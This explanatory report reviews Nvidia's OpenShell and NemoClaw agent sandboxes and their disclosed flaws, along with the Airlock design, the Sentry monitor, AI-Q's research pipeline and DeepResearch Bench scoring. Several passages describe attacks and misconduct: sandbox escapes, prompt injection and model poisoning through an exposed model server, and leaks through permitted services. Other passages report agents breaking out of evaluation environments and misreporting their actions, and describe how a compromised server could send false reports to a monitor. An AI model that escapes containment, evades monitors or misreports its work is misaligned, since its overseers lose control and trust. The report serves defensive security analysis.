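| An incomplete list of forbidden inputs in the interface that creates sandboxes | 9.9 | The same, and disrupt the service |
| Command injection by a malicious gateway | 8.8 | Run code on the computer of a user who connects to it |
| A bypass of the rules on web requests | 8.5 | Reach parts of a service that the policy forbids |
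| Command injection in the part that runs commands in a sandbox | 6.8 | Run commands outside the intended boundary |
| Faulty output from the proxy for model calls | 5.2 | Read or alter some data |

The sandbox escape shows that Nvidia's "even if compromised" launch claim was false, at least for the early software. An attacker needed only low privileges inside the sandbox, which a compromised agent has. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026), which reproduces Nvidia's record of the flaw, lists every version up to 0.0.33 as affected, including the one launched in March.

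The bypass of the web-request rules could let an agent reach a path that a rule blocked, even if the operator had written the rule correctly and the policy prover had confirmed that it stayed within the company's limits. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65092* (2026) lists the likely effects as disclosure of information and tampering with data.

No public exploit was known for any of the six flaws at the end of August. People who upgraded regularly were probably safe from the two worst well before they heard of them. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65083* (2026) gives the same range of affected versions for the flaw in sandbox creation, and Nvidia had reached version 0.0.37 by 11 May. However, anyone who stayed on an April version ran it for more than three months without a public warning.

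Nvidia has since rebuilt much of OpenShell, which removes some targets for attackers, but the new code may still have faults. Six flaws is not an alarming number for young software that does this much, though it is a reason to drop the word "cannot".

Agents may also find such faults themselves, so an operator can't assume that only a skilled human attacker would find a way out. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), a November paper from Imperial College London and Microsoft, cites an OpenAI report on agents that escaped different sandboxes during training.

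### Security flaws in NemoClaw

NemoClaw adds software around OpenShell, including an installer, chat connections and tools for running local models. Much of it runs outside the sandbox, where OpenShell's rules for the agent don't apply.

The first advisories came six weeks after the launch. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24222* (2026) dates one of them to 28 April and classes it as an exposure of sensitive system information. The UAE Cyber Security Council's *Multiple Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) warned in May that attackers could obtain information by getting a server to make requests on their behalf and through prompt injection, the threat that Nvidia built the product to contain.

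At least eight more NemoClaw flaws followed in August, with scores from 5.5 to 8.1. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65081* (2026) describes one that could let untrusted code run during installation. The sandbox may not exist yet at that point. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-65096* (2026) describes another that affected the bridge carrying Telegram messages to the agent.

eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) reported that NemoClaw could leave the local model server open to other machines without a password. Researchers at Oasis Security showed that a malicious web page could use this flaw to add hidden instructions to the model itself. The instructions persisted across conversations, even when the agent supplied a new system prompt. The attack did not require access to the sandbox.

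An operator who chooses a local model for privacy therefore also has to protect the model server. OpenShell would still have applied its rules to an agent with a poisoned model, but the agent might have followed the attacker's instructions wherever the rules allowed it.

Nvidia fixed the flaw on 25 August. Its bulletin lists version 0.0.25 both as affected and as containing the fix, so eSecurity Planet advised administrators to check for the specific code change instead of trusting the version number.

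### Comparison with containers and virtual machines

Two days after the launch, Nvidia made an even stronger claim about isolation in *Which AI agent sandbox enforces kernel-level isolation instead of just container-level?* (2026). It said that Landlock and seccomp work independently of the container, so escaping the container does not bypass them.

This is partly right. The kernel attaches these limits to the agent's processes, and a process that escaped its container would keep them. But an attacker might instead get a program outside the sandbox to run code, and that program wouldn't have the agent's limits. An attacker who exploited the kernel could remove the limits, the danger Red Hat warned about in July.

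OpenShell is often compared with containers and virtual machines as if an operator had to choose one. It actually runs on top of them, and adds rules that neither has by default:

| Method | What separates the agent from the host | Rules for network requests and keys |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | Container boundaries on a shared kernel | Usually few: the agent can reach most of the internet and read any key in the container |
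| OpenShell with containers | The same boundaries, with tighter limits on files and system calls | OpenShell checks requests and withholds registered keys |
| gVisor | A substitute kernel that handles most of the agent's system calls | The operator must add them |
| Small virtual machine | A separate kernel, and the software that runs the virtual machine | The operator must add them |
| OpenShell with its MicroVM driver | The same as for a small virtual machine | OpenShell checks requests and withholds registered keys |

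One kernel fault may be enough to get from an ordinary container to the host, whereas an attacker who takes over the agent's kernel in a small virtual machine still has to break through the software that runs the machine. MicroVM is therefore the better driver for an agent that will run untrusted code, unless the job needs raw database connections, which OpenShell supports only on Docker and Podman. gVisor's support for graphics processors is experimental and lags behind Nvidia's drivers, according to *Steerability via constraints* (2026), a paper on a rival sandbox for coding agents.

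Nobody seems to have measured how much safer each method is against a capable agent, so the ranking in this section is based on how the methods work. *Steerability via constraints* leaves a systematic comparison with OpenShell to future work. SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute, tests whether models can break out of a sandbox with a known type of flaw. As of June it covered only containers, not gVisor or small virtual machines, according to *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026). Abdollahi and colleagues cite cases in which agents broke out of virtual machines.

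*Airlock* goes further than any of these methods. Abdollahi and colleagues split OpenShell between two virtual machines, and the processor protects each machine's memory from the other machine and from the host. One machine holds the agent and OpenShell's small program in the sandbox. The other holds the supervisor and the gateway, and provides the agent's machine with its only network connection and its only disk.

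An agent that took complete control of its own machine, including the kernel, would still have to send every request to the supervisor, including requests to open files. In ordinary OpenShell, Landlock applies the file rules from inside the sandbox, but in Airlock the second machine also checks each request to open a file. The second machine copies its log to an outside ledger that accepts new entries but never changes old ones, and it won't open a new encrypted web connection until the ledger has recorded it.

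Airlock added little to the time tasks took. Abdollahi and colleagues ran OpenClaw on 12 tasks, six times each, and the average task took 91.4 seconds with Airlock, compared with 85.7 seconds with OpenShell in one machine. Adding the outside ledger raised the average to 95.0 seconds. Most of the time was spent waiting for the AI model, so the total rose only slightly even though the work on the local machine increased by 33%. The speeds are approximate because no commercial processor yet had the Arm features that Airlock needs, so the researchers imitated them on a small development board. They argue that the design is secure but didn't have anyone attack it.

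Airlock does not prevent Pearl's attacks either. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude the misuse of permitted services from their guarantees. If the policy allows an upload to GitHub, the second machine will send it.

### Mistakes in the policy

OpenShell enforces the policy it is given, even a bad one. Some mistakes come from its defaults. The proxy logs forbidden web requests but does not block them unless the operator chooses `enforce`, and older versions could start without file protection on an unsuitable kernel.

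Others come from the changes needed to make the agent work. Before testing, Pearl had to add OpenAI's host to the policy, allow Node to use the chat service Discord, and correct the program listed for npm. Any normal user would have made the same changes, and later versions include some of them. But a rule for Node covers any JavaScript in the sandbox, and an operator trying to get rid of an error message is unlikely to think of that.

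Pirch and colleagues kept to default settings because, they argue, a product's security shouldn't depend on its user's expertise, and an average user can't be expected to know how to choose stricter settings. A company's security team can set a maximum policy for its users, but someone using NemoClaw at home has to get the policy right alone.

### What Sentry adds

Nvidia responded in the autumn by putting a second control outside the server's main processor. In its post of 28 September, Nvidia wrote that agents at several frontier labs had broken out of their evaluation environments, and that some had misreported what they did. It attributed this to a combination of tools, time and ambiguous instructions, and concluded that agents need controls that don't depend on their cooperation.

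The Open Agent Safety Platform, announced that day, combines OpenShell with a monitoring program called Sentry. The OpenShell Reference Architecture, which Nvidia described on 21 October, uses the same combination. The architecture is a design for companies to build from, so they can't get all of it by installing a program.

OpenShell and the agent run on the server's main processor, which is a Vera CPU in Nvidia's design. Sentry runs on a BlueField-4, a network card with its own processor and memory that Nvidia calls a data processing unit (DPU). In the large Vera Rubin systems, the server's only path to the AI model goes through the BlueField-4. In Nvidia's diagram, the agent's connection to its tools and data also goes through this card.

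OpenShell's supervisor therefore checks each request against the policy, and any request it allows then reaches a second checkpoint, the BlueField-4, on its way out. An attacker who has escaped the sandbox and taken over the server's kernel can turn off the supervisor, but Sentry runs on a different processor with a different operating system. The attacker would need a second flaw, in the BlueField-4 or its connection to the server.

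Nvidia says Sentry links an agent's interactions and tool use with OpenShell's policy decisions in one record. That record could reveal harmful sequences of individually permitted actions, which checking each request separately misses.

It is less clear how much Sentry can detect on its own. Agents normally encrypt their traffic, and a network card that can't decrypt it can detect only its destination and volume. OpenShell makes policy decisions on the server, so Sentry presumably gets them from there. An attacker who controlled the server could then send Sentry false reports, though hiding the traffic itself would be much harder.

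Sentry's coverage also depends on where the model runs. If the model is on the same server as the agent, the agent's calls to it don't need to cross the network card, and Sentry would have only the agent's other traffic to analyze. The agent's operations on local files don't need to cross the card either.

### What "quarantine within milliseconds" rests on

Nvidia says that Sentry can enforce policy on traffic in real time, at the full speed of the connection. It also says that BlueField-4 and Sentry can quarantine an agent "within milliseconds when policy violations are detected". The second claim appears in the summary at the top of Nvidia's October post, which Nvidia generated with its Nemotron model. Below the summary, Nvidia warns that such text may be incomplete and that readers should verify it. The summary gives no measurement and doesn't define "quarantine", which for a network card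 most likely means cutting the agent's connections.

The speed is plausible because a card that already handles all of a server's traffic can stop forwarding some of it almost immediately. Cutting off the model would also stop the agent from planning further steps, though a script the agent had already started could keep running on the server.

But the milliseconds are counted from when Sentry detects a violation, and detection is the hard part. Sentry could easily recognise a request to a forbidden address and block it before any data left. But uploading a stolen document to a permitted site breaks no rule, so Sentry would have to infer from the agent's behaviour that something was wrong, and by then the document might be gone. An operator would need to know how often Sentry would detect such a theft and how often it would cut off an agent doing legitimate work, but there seems to be no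 independent test of either.

| Problem | What Sentry can contribute |
|---|---|
| Harm within the agent's permissions | It may recognise a suspicious sequence of actions and stop the agent from continuing |
| A fault in OpenShell or the kernel | It can keep monitoring and blocking traffic after an attacker has taken over the server |
| A mistake in the policy | It helps only if someone has given it separate, stricter rules |

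Sentry therefore mainly protects against software faults, where OpenShell most needed a second line of defence. It does less to prevent the kind of leak that Pearl demonstrated, which requires no fault. Abdollahi and colleagues mention Sentry as one way to move Airlock's checks onto a network card. For this to work, they say, the design must protect the memory that the card shares with the server, tie the card's policy to the right agent, and leave no route around the card.

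The monitor also requires a BlueField-4, which laptops and most companies' existing servers don't have. Users without one can get some of the same benefit by using the MicroVM driver, upgrading promptly and sending the sandbox's traffic through a separate firewall. None of these measures will stop an agent from misusing a site it has permission to use, so the most effective precaution is to keep confidential files out of any sandbox whose agent can post to the public internet.

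## How AI-Q researches a question and what it costs

AI-Q, the research agent in Nvidia's toolkit, answers simple questions with a few searches and passes harder ones to a group of agents that plan, search and write a report. At launch, Nvidia claimed that AI-Q can cut the cost of a query by more than half if an expensive frontier model coordinates the work and cheaper Nemotron models do the research. Whether it saves that much depends on how AI-Q divides the work.

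### Choosing a short or a deep search

In a tutorial, Nvidia gives two sample questions about the same subject. One is "What is the deepest place on earth?" The other is a request to compare the Challenger Deep in the Pacific with Veryovkina Cave and the Kola Superdeep Borehole, give the uncertainty of each measurement, and summarize expeditions since 2020.

According to Nvidia's *Architecture Overview*, every question first goes to an intent classifier, a single call to a language model. The classifier determines whether the user wants research and, if so, whether a short search is enough. A greeting or a question about AI-Q itself gets an immediate reply.

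The first sample question would go to the shallow researcher, a single agent that searches, then writes a brief answer with citations. The tutorial's settings limit it to ten model calls and five tool calls. Nvidia says simple questions take seconds.

If the short search fails, AI-Q can switch to a deep one. To decide, it simply checks whether the answer is empty or contains a phrase such as "unable to find" in its last 800 characters. This check misses confident wrong answers. It can also trigger an unnecessary deep search after a correct answer, such as one that ends by reporting that an expedition was unable to find the bottom of a cave.

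The second sample question would go to the clarifier, which can ask the user for missing context and the kind of output they want, such as a table or a long report. Correcting a misunderstanding at this stage avoids wasting the deep search that follows, which may take dozens of model calls.

### Planning the research

*How NVIDIA AI-Q Reached #1 on DeepResearch Bench I and II* (Biswas, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the deep search that Nvidia entered in two benchmarks in March. The search has three main parts: a planner, a researcher and an orchestrator that directs both.

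The planner works in two stages. First, a subagent called the scout runs broad searches to find out what information exists. Then a second subagent, the architect, uses the results to write an outline, a list of search queries and quality requirements for the report. The architect also runs its own searches to check that the outline makes sense.

A model that writes an outline before searching has to rely on its training. It might plan a long section on a subject with almost no published evidence, or leave out an expedition that happened after its training ended. For the question about deep places, the scout might find many recent measurements of the Challenger Deep and few of the cave, and the architect could then plan the sections to match.

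The plan is a structured file. The tutorial's example plan, about two ways of giving a model access to company documents, contains a title, a table of contents and search queries. Each query comes with the sections it should support and the reason for asking it.

### Five specialists with the same tools

The orchestrator sends the researcher one focused task from the plan at a time. The researcher then starts several specialists in parallel. They all use the same search tools, Tavily for web pages and Serper for academic papers, but each has different instructions. The last column gives invented examples for the question about deep places.

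| Specialist | What it looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence Gatherer | Facts and figures from authoritative sources | The latest depth measurements |
| Mechanism Explorer | Causes and theories | How gravity affects a pressure-based depth reading |
| Comparator | Direct comparisons and trade-offs | How sonar and pressure sensors differ in accuracy |
| Critic | Counterarguments, limitations and failures | Disputes over a claimed record |
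| Horizon Scanner | Recent developments and trends | Expeditions from the past year |

Biswas and colleagues say that specialists often find evidence a single general researcher would miss. This is plausible, because an agent that has found a good figure for the depth of a trench may not go on to search for criticism of that figure. But the five specialists run on the same model and search the same sources, so they are less independent than five human experts would be. If many websites have copied one wrong number, all five may accept it.

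The researcher combines the findings into one brief with citations. A model with a fresh context then compares the brief with the specialists' original findings and restores anything relevant that the brief left out.

### Why subagents return only summaries

A specialist may read many web pages, but it returns only its conclusions. The researcher uses them to write a brief for the orchestrator, which never receives the raw search results.

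Biswas and colleagues say this is meant to protect the quality of the orchestrator's reasoning. Search results are long and full of irrelevant text, and models tend to overlook instructions buried in the middle of a very long context. In the tutorial's version, the researcher likewise receives the finished plan without the planner's reasoning.

Summaries also save a lot of money, because a harness sends the whole context to the model again at every step. If 20 searches return 5,000 tokens each and the orchestrator then calls its model ten more times with the raw results in its context, those calls would include a million tokens of search results. Nvidia's guide to measuring costs uses an example price of $2.50 per million input tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, so the results would cost $2.50 before any discount for repeated text. A 3,000-token brief in their place would cost less than eight cents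 over the same ten calls.

However, the orchestrator can't use facts that a summary omits, and it can't easily detect that they are missing. The comparison with the original findings reduces this risk. Summaries also give only limited protection against prompt injection, because an instruction planted on a web page reaches the specialist that reads the page and could end up in the summary.

### Filling gaps and checking citations

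After the first round of research, the orchestrator checks the briefs against the planner's quality requirements. If the plan called for the uncertainty of each depth and the briefs omit it for the borehole, the orchestrator sends the researcher back to find it. The orchestrator then writes the report.

AI-Q has also checked its citations since version 2.0. It records the address of every source its tools return, and after it writes the report, ordinary code compares each citation with this record. According to Nvidia's *Deep Researcher Agent*, the code removes citations that don't match, along with shortened or garbled web addresses, and renumbers the rest.

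This catches references that the model has invented, a common fault in AI-written reports. But the code doesn't check whether a source supports the sentence that cites it. It also accepts some inexact matches, including a longer address that begins with one AI-Q retrieved. If AI-Q had retrieved `example.org/reports`, a made-up page at `example.org/reports/trench-depths` could pass. Nvidia describes removing the bad citation but not the claim attached to it, so readers should be wary of precise figures without a reference.

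### Keeping a long run going

Each agent and subagent often takes more than 32 steps, alternating between model calls and tool calls. Small faults matter at that length. If each step had a 1% chance of ending the run, about 28% of 32-step runs would fail, and a deep search involves several such agents. Biswas and colleagues therefore added four safeguards, based on failures they found in records of earlier runs:

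- **Repairing tool names.** A model sometimes asks for a tool that doesn't exist, for example `web_search` when the real name is `advanced_web_search_tool`. The software cleans up the name, checks it against known alternatives and looks for the closest match.
- **Retrying after empty replies.** A reasoning model sometimes writes out its thinking and then stops without calling a tool or giving an answer. A harness would normally take this as the end of the job. AI-Q keeps the reasoning in the context and calls the model again.
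- **Limiting tool calls.** Every agent has its own maximum. When an agent reaches it, the software first tells the model to start writing up its findings, and then takes the tools away so that it can only produce text.
- **Checking the report's form.** The software checks the length of the report and its sections. If the report is incomplete, it asks the model to continue.

The limit on tool calls also caps search fees, which affect the total cost more than one might expect. None of the four safeguards checks whether the report is accurate.

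### Merging several reports and rewriting the result

AI-Q has two optional steps for users who want the best possible report and will pay for it. The first, which Biswas and colleagues call an ensemble, runs several complete deep searches on the same question in parallel. A model reads all the reports, chooses one as the base and adds material that appears only in the others. A final proofreading pass removes traces of the process.

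Merging reports from separate runs makes the final report more comprehensive because each run finds different sources, but it doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Some other programs that use repeated runs keep the answer most runs agree on, which filters out one-off mistakes. AI-Q's merging step instead looks for content that only one report contains, which can include those mistakes.

The second optional step, the refiner, prompts a model to rewrite the finished report by replacing vague claims with numbers, adding detail about the people and organisations involved, building comparison tables and explaining causes more fully. The model can often find a real number in the researcher's briefs, but the instruction to add numbers may lead it to produce one where the evidence supports only a vague statement.

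Nvidia derived the refiner's instructions by comparison with reference reports that the same pipeline had produced using only frontier models. In effect, the refiner revises the cheaper system's reports to be more like what the more expensive one would have produced.

### Training Nemotron for the job

For the benchmarks, the researcher and its specialists ran on a version of Nemotron 3 Super customized through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce examples of good work. Nemotron 3 Super has 120 billion parameters and uses about 12 billion of them for each token.

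Each training example is a trajectory, a record of the steps an agent took to research a question. Biswas and colleagues collected about 40,000 research questions from three public datasets: 21,000 from ResearchQA, 17,000 from OpenScholar and 2,457 from Fathom-DeepResearch-SFT. They then ran GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, through AI-Q's planning, research and writing steps to produce about 80,000 trajectories. The searches were real, so Nemotron could learn from the messy results that search services return.

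Another Nvidia model scored the completed trajectories for qualities such as accuracy, relevance and readability, and about 67,000 remained after filtering. Biswas and colleagues write that most trajectories ran out of time or exceeded their limit on tool calls, which doesn't quite fit the numbers, since 67,000 is 84% of 80,000. Perhaps the 80,000 included only trajectories that finished.

Training Nemotron took one pass through the 67,000 examples, in 5,615 steps of about 12 examples each. The run lasted about 25 hours on 128 Nvidia H100 processors, or about 3,200 processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 to $4 per processor-hour, it would have cost $6,400 to $12,800. That excludes generating the trajectories, including their searches, which may well have cost more. Even so, a large company could afford to repeat the process with questions from its own field.

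It's harder to know how much the training helped. GPT-OSS-120B is about the same size as Nemotron 3 Super, so Nemotron probably learned the habits of this workflow, such as when to search again and how to cite, more than any deeper skill. Biswas and colleagues call the training a major factor in their results but don't report how the untrained model performed in the same role. They also give no separate figures for the specialists, the safeguards or the optional steps.

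### How later versions differ

The default installation of AI-Q isn't the system that Biswas and colleagues describe. According to Nvidia's *Change Log*, the code for the two benchmark results is in separate branches (parallel copies of a project's code) named `drb1` and `drb2`. The tutorial's code for the ordinary version has only two subagents, a planner and a researcher, with no scout, architect or specialists.

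Version 2.0 was a complete rewrite of an older research assistant. Version 2.1 added a tool for measuring costs and a way for other agents to use AI-Q as a skill. With version 2.2, Nvidia changed the deep search again:

| | Benchmark system, March 2026 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before planning | The scout searches broadly | An optional source router suggests which sources to use |
| Research | Specialists take different approaches to the same task | Up to six workers each take a different query from the plan |
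| What the orchestrator does | Directs the research and writes the report | Directs the other agents and does no searching |
| Who writes the report | The orchestrator | A separate writer, which can't search |

The new design is simpler and should make failures easier to repair. If two of six workers fail, AI-Q keeps the notes from the other four and repeats only the failed queries. Each worker reports gaps in what it found, though Nvidia's description includes no separate round of research to fill them. Version 2.2 no longer lets users approve or correct the plan before research begins, as version 2.0 did, so they may not discover a bad plan until the report arrives.

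Nvidia's *AI-Q Blueprint Helm Chart*, a package for installing AI-Q on Kubernetes, reached version 2.2.1 on 22 August. By late November, Nvidia had renamed AI-Q the "NVIDIA Deep Researcher Agent". The agent can now answer questions about a finished report, extend the report with new research, and use a sandbox such as OpenShell to run code it writes.

In AI-Q, the source router's choices and the planner's notes on which tools to use for a query are only advisory. Every worker can use all the tools allowed for the request. If those include both internal documents and web search, a worker that has read a confidential file can send private text from it to an outside company in a search query.

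To prevent this, a user can select only internal sources for a request. AI-Q then removes the other registered tools before the research starts. But it doesn't remove tools that the operator never entered in its list of data sources, so an operator should check that the web search tool is on that list.

### Testing the cost claim

Most of the text in a deep search passes through the researcher. Biswas and colleagues report that it handled four times as many tokens as the planner and orchestrator combined, or 80% of the total. The saving from a cheaper research model then follows from simple arithmetic. If a search that uses a frontier model throughout costs 1, and the open model's price per token is a fraction *p* of the frontier model's, the mix costs:

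0.2 + 0.8 × *p*

This is only an illustration. It assumes both models use the same number of tokens for the same work, in the same ratio of input to output, and leaves out search fees.

| Open model's price, compared with the frontier model's | Cost of the mix | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.24 | 76% |
| 10% | 0.28 | 72% |
| 37.5% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 50% | 0.60 | 40% |

So the mix saves more than half if the open model costs less than 37.5% as much as the frontier model. The current edition of Nvidia's *Profiling and Cost Analysis* gives example prices of $0.12 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for Nemotron 3 Super, against $2.50 and $10 for GPT-5.2, a ratio of about 5%. At those prices, Nemotron would have to use seven and a half times as many tokens as GPT-5.2 on the research before the saving dropped to half. Nvidia's claim is therefore reasonable for model fees,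 though a company that would otherwise use a cheaper closed model throughout would save less.

Search fees reduce the saving because they stay the same whichever model does the research. In an earlier edition of the same guide, Nvidia reported that a run of five benchmark questions made about 95 web searches at 1.6 cents each. The searches cost about $1.52, roughly 30% of the total, which implies a total of about $5, or $1 a question. This seems to be the only measured cost Nvidia has published for AI-Q, and five questions is a small sample.

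How well the run supports the claim depends on which models it used, which Nvidia didn't specify. The example prices beside the figure were for GPT-5.2 and a smaller Nemotron, so the run probably used a mix. If so, the same work with GPT-5.2 throughout would have cost about $3.25 a question, and the mix saved about 69%, which supports the claim. If the run used a frontier model throughout, switching the research to Nemotron would have reduced the cost from $1 to about 47 cents, a saving of 53%, which is only just enough to support it.

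The advertised 50% saving is lost when AI-Q merges reports from several searches. If the open model costs a tenth as much as the frontier model, one mixed search costs 0.28 times as much as a search that uses the frontier model throughout. Two mixed searches cost 0.56 times as much, which is already too much for a 50% saving, and four cost 1.12 times as much. These figures exclude the fees for merging and rewriting the reports and for the additional web searches. Biswas and colleagues don't give the number of searches they merged, so four is only an example, but they list merging and rewriting among the four ingredients central to their benchmark results. A buyer therefore shouldn't expect the quality of the benchmark reports and the advertised saving from the same setup.

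(The mix would still be cheaper than merging four reports from a frontier model, which would cost 4. That comparison matters only to someone who would otherwise have paid for all four.)

The low token price may also be hard to get. Nvidia warns that its hosted service for Nemotron 3 Super has limited capacity because of high demand and sometimes rejects requests. It recommends that companies with steady workloads run the model themselves, which means paying for processors instead of tokens. The cost per question then depends on how heavily they use the hardware. A company that runs only a few reports a day could easily pay more than it would for a frontier model.

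Nvidia hasn't published a comparison of AI-Q's cost and report quality with and without its mix of models. The closest evidence comes from LangChain, the company whose Deep Agents software AI-Q uses. According to Nvidia, LangChain cut costs by 74% on 145 Deep Agents tasks by sending only 7% of model calls to a frontier model, "at a 6% accuracy tradeoff". LangChain used NeMo Switchyard, which picks a model for each step, whereas AI-Q assigns one to each role, so the figures may not apply to AI-Q. They do suggest that a large saving is realistic, with some loss of accuracy.

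A company can test the claim on its own questions with Nvidia's cost tool, which adds up the model and search fees for each one. But the company can no longer use the tool to confirm that the researcher handles 80% of the tokens. Since Nvidia redesigned the deep search, the tool may count the workers' model calls as the orchestrator's and the writer's calls as the researcher's. It also treats any search service without a listed price as free, so the total will be too low if an operator forgets to enter a price.

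## What first place on DeepResearch Bench shows

In March 2026, AI-Q scored 55.95 on DeepResearch Bench and 54.50 on DeepResearch Bench II, and Biswas and colleagues announced that it ranked first on both. The two scores measure different things. The first means that an AI judge gave AI-Q's reports about 1.27 times as many marks as a set of reference reports. The second means that AI-Q's reports passed a little over half of a long list of yes-or-no checks.

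Biswas and colleagues name no runners-up, so it's hard to tell how large AI-Q's lead was. The nearest comparisons date from two months earlier. *Deep Researcher with Sequential Plan Reflection and Candidates Crossover* (2026) lists OpenAI's research agent at 46.45 on the first benchmark, 9.5 points below AI-Q's later score. Li, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *DeepResearch Bench II* that even the strongest systems they tested passed fewer than 50% of the second benchmark's checks, so AI-Q scored at least 4.5 points higher. Other agents may have joined the leaderboards in those two months, so its lead on each could have been smaller.

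### How an AI judge scores a report

For *DeepResearch Bench*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) set 100 research tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, across 22 fields. To reflect what people ask for, they collected 96,147 questions that users had put to chatbots with web search, picked out the 44,019 that needed extended research, and used the mix of subjects in those to decide how many tasks each field got. People with doctorates or more than five years' experience in a field then wrote the tasks.

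The headline score comes from a method called RACE. For each task, an AI model acts as the judge and compares the agent's report with a reference report on the same question:

1. The judge decides how much weight to give comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability for this task.
2. It writes detailed criteria for each of the four qualities and gives them weights too.
3. It reads both reports and marks them on every criterion.
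4. The benchmark's software adds up the weighted marks and calculates the score.

The formula is:

score = 100 × agent's marks / (agent's marks + reference's marks)

Here is an example with invented weights and marks out of ten:

| Quality | Weight | Agent's report | Reference report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 30% | 8 | 7 |
| Insight | 35% | 8 | 6 |
| Instruction-following | 20% | 9 | 8 |
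| Readability | 15% | 7 | 7 |
| Weighted total | | 8.05 | 6.85 |

The agent's score would be 100 × 8.05 / 14.90, or about 54. If the two reports had earned the same marks, the score would have been 50. AI-Q's 55.95 corresponds to 55.95 / 44.05, or 1.27 times the reference's marks. (This is approximate, because the benchmark averages the scores for 100 tasks.)

Du and colleagues took the reference reports from the April 2025 version of Google's Gemini Deep Research, not from human experts. A score above 50 therefore means the judge preferred an agent's reports to those of a commercial AI product that was almost a year old when Nvidia announced its result. Du and colleagues use a reference because judges tend to give every report high marks when they read it on its own.

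The formula also compresses the highest scores. If the judge gives a reference report 75% of the available marks, even a perfect report scores only 57.1. A one-point lead near the top can therefore reflect a larger difference in marks than it suggests, but it may also be hard to distinguish from noise.

### The separate test of citations

The RACE judge doesn't open the sources that a report cites. Du and colleagues test citations with a second method, FACT. An AI model extracts each claim and its cited web address, and removes duplicates. Software then retrieves the page's text, and the model decides whether it supports the claim. FACT measures the percentage of citations that support their claims and the average number of such citations per report.

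Agents that do well on RACE don't necessarily do well on FACT. These are some of the 2025 results:

| System | RACE score | Citations that support the claim | Supported citations per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 48.88 | 81.44% | 111.21 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 46.98 | 77.96% | 40.79 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 42.25 | 90.24% | 31.26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with web search | 28.48 | 94.04% | 9.78 |

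Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the most reliable citations of the 16 systems tested and the lowest RACE score. Gemini Deep Research had the highest RACE score, but nearly one in five of its citations failed the check.

Biswas and colleagues give no FACT result for AI-Q, but they write that leading on both benchmarks means it produces "polished well-cited reports", which RACE can't show. According to the README for *DeepResearch Bench*, the organisers recommend that entrants submit FACT results but don't require them.

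Even a perfect FACT result wouldn't prove that a report was true. If a website gives the wrong depth for the Challenger Deep and an agent copies the figure and cites the site, the citation passes.

### Seventy checks per report

DeepResearch Bench II tests for specific content. Li and colleagues wrote a research task to match each of 132 expert articles, then broke the articles down into 9,430 yes-or-no checks, an average of 71 per task. AI-Q's score of 54.50 means that it passed about 55% of the checks.

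Machine Heart's *What Does DeepResearch Bench Measure?* gives the example of checking whether a report identifies a mismatch of occupations as the cause of workers leaving small cities. A report that merely discusses workers leaving small cities would fail. If a check involves a number, it states the correct value and the allowed error. The judge therefore doesn't need to know the answer, only to find it in the report. This is much easier than deciding how insightful a report is.

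An AI model drafted the checks from the articles and rejected the ones that didn't match their source. People then revised them, and experts spent more than 400 hours on the review. According to the README for *DeepResearch Bench II* (2025), the judge gives 1 for a check that the report passes, 0 if the report doesn't mention the point, and -1 if the supporting evidence comes from a forbidden source, such as the expert article itself. The penalty depends on what the report cites, so an agent that used the article without citing it would presumably escape the penalty, though nothing suggests that AI-Q did this.

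The checks fall into three groups: information recall, analysis and presentation. Recall seems to dominate the total. In September 2026, the Chinese company Meituan reported in its *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* that its agent scored 46.42% on recall, 60.69% on analysis and 83.13% on presentation. The overall score was 51.35%, much closer to the recall score than to the others. Biswas and colleagues give only AI-Q's total, so we can't tell whether it failed mainly recall or analysis checks.

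A score of 54.50 still leaves a large gap, because Li and colleagues meant every check to cover something essential to the task. But the checks are based on the evidence chosen for one article, so a report that reached a sound conclusion from different studies could fail many of them. According to Machine Heart, the benchmark's creators also acknowledge that the expert articles may contain mistakes and that the AI model may have invented details when it extracted the checks.

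Other research agents also have incomplete coverage. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 research agents in October, using about 300 checks per task generated from the connections between subjects on Wikipedia. The best agent scored 57.04% on its measure of coverage.

### Are these "accuracy leaderboards"?

Nvidia has called the two rankings "accuracy leaderboards", but its own *Benchmarks* documentation more precisely describes DeepResearch Bench as a measure of "report quality". It lists a different test, FreshQA, for factual accuracy, with 600 questions about current knowledge.

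"Report quality" is the better description of what DeepResearch Bench measures. If an agent invented an expedition to the Challenger Deep and described it in detail, the RACE judge might detect the invention from its training data. Otherwise, it could give the report extra marks for comprehensiveness. FACT would probably detect the invention if the agent cited a real but irrelevant source, but the 55.95 score doesn't include FACT.

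"Accuracy" fits DeepResearch Bench II better, since a report has to contain correct facts to pass most of the checks. However, the benchmark measures how many expected facts the report contains, not how many of its claims are correct. The invented expedition would not lower the agent's score unless a check happened to cover it. An agent can therefore raise its score by including more material, even if some of it is wrong. AI-Q's optional merging step adds material, and Biswas and colleagues say it directly improves information recall.

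Neither score measures how often AI-Q is wrong. To find that out, people would need to check a random sample of claims from its reports.

### How often the judge agrees with people

Du and colleagues tested RACE on reports from four agents for 50 of the Chinese tasks. Three experts scored the reports on each task. The researchers then compared reports in pairs and counted how often RACE gave the higher score to the same report as the experts, which would happen half the time by chance.

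| What they compared with the experts | Agreement on the better report |
|---|---|
| Other experts | 68.44% |
| RACE | 71.33% |
| RACE with the two reports in the opposite order | 69.56% |
| RACE without a reference report | 66.56% |
| RACE with OpenAI's o3 as the judge | 68.11% |
| A simple request to the judge for a score | 58.89% |

RACE agreed with the experts slightly more often than they agreed with one another, which is a good result for an automatic method. The experts disagreed about which report was better almost a third of the time, which shows how subjective the task is and limits how closely any judge can match their views.

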